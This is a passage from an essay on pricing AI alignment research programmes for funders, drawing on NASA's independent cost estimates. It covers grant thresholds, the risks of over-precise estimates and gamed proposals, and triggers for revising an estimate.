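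A threshold of $5 million seems reasonable to start with. It is the top of Open Philanthropy's usual range, so most grants would be exempt. For requests between $1 million and $5 million, a two-day first pass would cost about $3,600. If a funder plans ten grants of $600,000 for the same agenda, it should have them assessed together.

The 2010 survey's thresholds of $350 million and $75 million were far higher than the $5 million threshold for an alignment assessment. Aerospace could have charged $1 million to evaluate a $350 million mission and added less than 0.3 percent to its cost. An alignment assessment would add 4 percent to the cost of a $5 million agenda, so it has to change decisions fairly often to be worth the money.

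### How an assessment could do harm

An S-curve looks more exact than the guesses behind it. Suppose an assessor estimates a median cost of $18 million for one programme and $25 million for another, both with a spread of 0.6. If the errors are independent, there is only about a 65 percent chance that the first programme will cost less. To be 80 percent sure, the second median would have to be about twice the first. A funder could treat two programmes as equally expensive unless one median is at least double the other. This rule prevents decisions based on small differences, but it depends on the spread, which is also a guess.

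Young ideas will tend to look expensive because they have vague plans and large threats. The assessor can reduce this bias by pricing a young idea only up to its first real test, and the $5 million threshold exempts most of them. These measures are enough for an idea that two people can try on a small model in six months, but they don't help much if the idea can only be tested on a very large model, where the first experiment alone might cost $5 million.

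Asking for more detail to improve the estimate can also make research worse. The National Academies found that surveys tended to over-define missions to get better cost figures, which could stifle creative approaches. They recommended reference missions, which are designs detailed enough to price but not meant as blueprints. An alignment team could submit a reference plan with 80 autoencoders and remain free to use the Jacobian lens instead, provided it kept the same claim, trials and definition of failure. The funder's estimate would then cover a plan the team might abandon, so the assessor would still need to allow for a change of method.

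Teams will also learn what the assessor wants to read. They might propose decision points they are almost sure to pass, or use an AI system to write a convincing plan for work they haven't thought through. Persinger told astronomers that "a well written proposal is not required", because Aerospace asks questions when information is missing. An alignment assessor could interview the engineers and request a short test run, both of which are harder to fake than a document. It could also keep a record of each team's estimates and add more to the next request from a team whose estimate was far too low. New teams would have no record, so the interview and test run would matter most for them.

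A team might also split a $10 million programme into three requests to stay under the threshold. The funder can prevent this by adding up the team's requests for the same claim over three years, but the team could still stay under it by applying to different funders.

Another risk is that funders who share one assessment will all make the same mistake. Suppose each of four funders has a 30 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good programme. If they judge it independently, the chance that all four will reject it is less than 1 percent. If they all follow one report with the same error rate, the chance is 30 percent. Funders' mistakes are never completely independent, so the real difference is smaller. Still, at least one funder should record its own view before reading the report, and the proponents should be able to publish a reply alongside it. Even then, the funder may change its view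 once it sees that the others agree.

### Keeping the estimates current

The section of the U.S. Code that requires independent estimates for decadal surveys also requires NASA to ask each survey committee to name conditions or events that would justify re-examining its priorities, such as significant cost growth or scientific and technological advances. In November 2011 Congress also told NASA to follow the planetary survey's decision rules. An alignment funder could get a similar effect by writing decision rules into its grant agreements.

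Even one year may be too long to rely on an alignment estimate, and ten years would be far too long. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* notes that the International AI Safety Report, which is normally annual, needed an early update in 2025 because AI was advancing so fast. The compute prices and AI agent costs in an estimate could reasonably expire after six months, and the rest after 12. The funder could keep paying for a stage that had already started, but couldn't approve a new one on an expired estimate.

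Some events should reopen an estimate sooner. These triggers would suit the invented programme:

| Trigger | What the assessor rechecks |
|---|---|
| The rental price of the planned chip changes by 25 percent | Compute costs |
| A much cheaper method does well on a task the tools are meant for | The choice of method and the chance of passing the blind trials |
| A company signs an access agreement, changes it or withdraws | The cost and timing of stage 3 |
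| The company replaces the model planned for stage 3 | Whether the tools are still likely to work, and their cost |
| AI agents complete a similar engineering task without help | The number of engineers |
| A lead leaves, or a stage runs three months late or 25 percent over its estimate | Staff costs, threats and the median |

The percentages and months are judgements, but the assessor can test the triggers against recent events. For an estimate made in January 2026, the rise in chip prices would have set off the first trigger by October, and the Jacobian lens the second in July. An estimate from mid-2024 would have needed revision in 2025, after Google DeepMind's tests of linear probes. In each case the funder could have reconsidered the autoencoders before paying for the most expensive training runs.

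Reviews will be frequent, because if each of the six triggers has an independent 30 percent chance of occurring in a given year, there is an 88 percent chance of at least one. The assessor should therefore recheck only the affected part of the assessment. Adding a new chip price to the cost model takes an hour, while a new method might require fresh forecasts from all nine raters. The $63,000 for updates would cover several small corrections but not two complete reassessments.

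Writing the review triggers in advance also keeps proponents from demanding a review only when the news is good, and a funder from using a minor setback as an excuse to leave. But nobody will think of every event that matters, so the estimate needs to expire on a set date even if no trigger has occurred.
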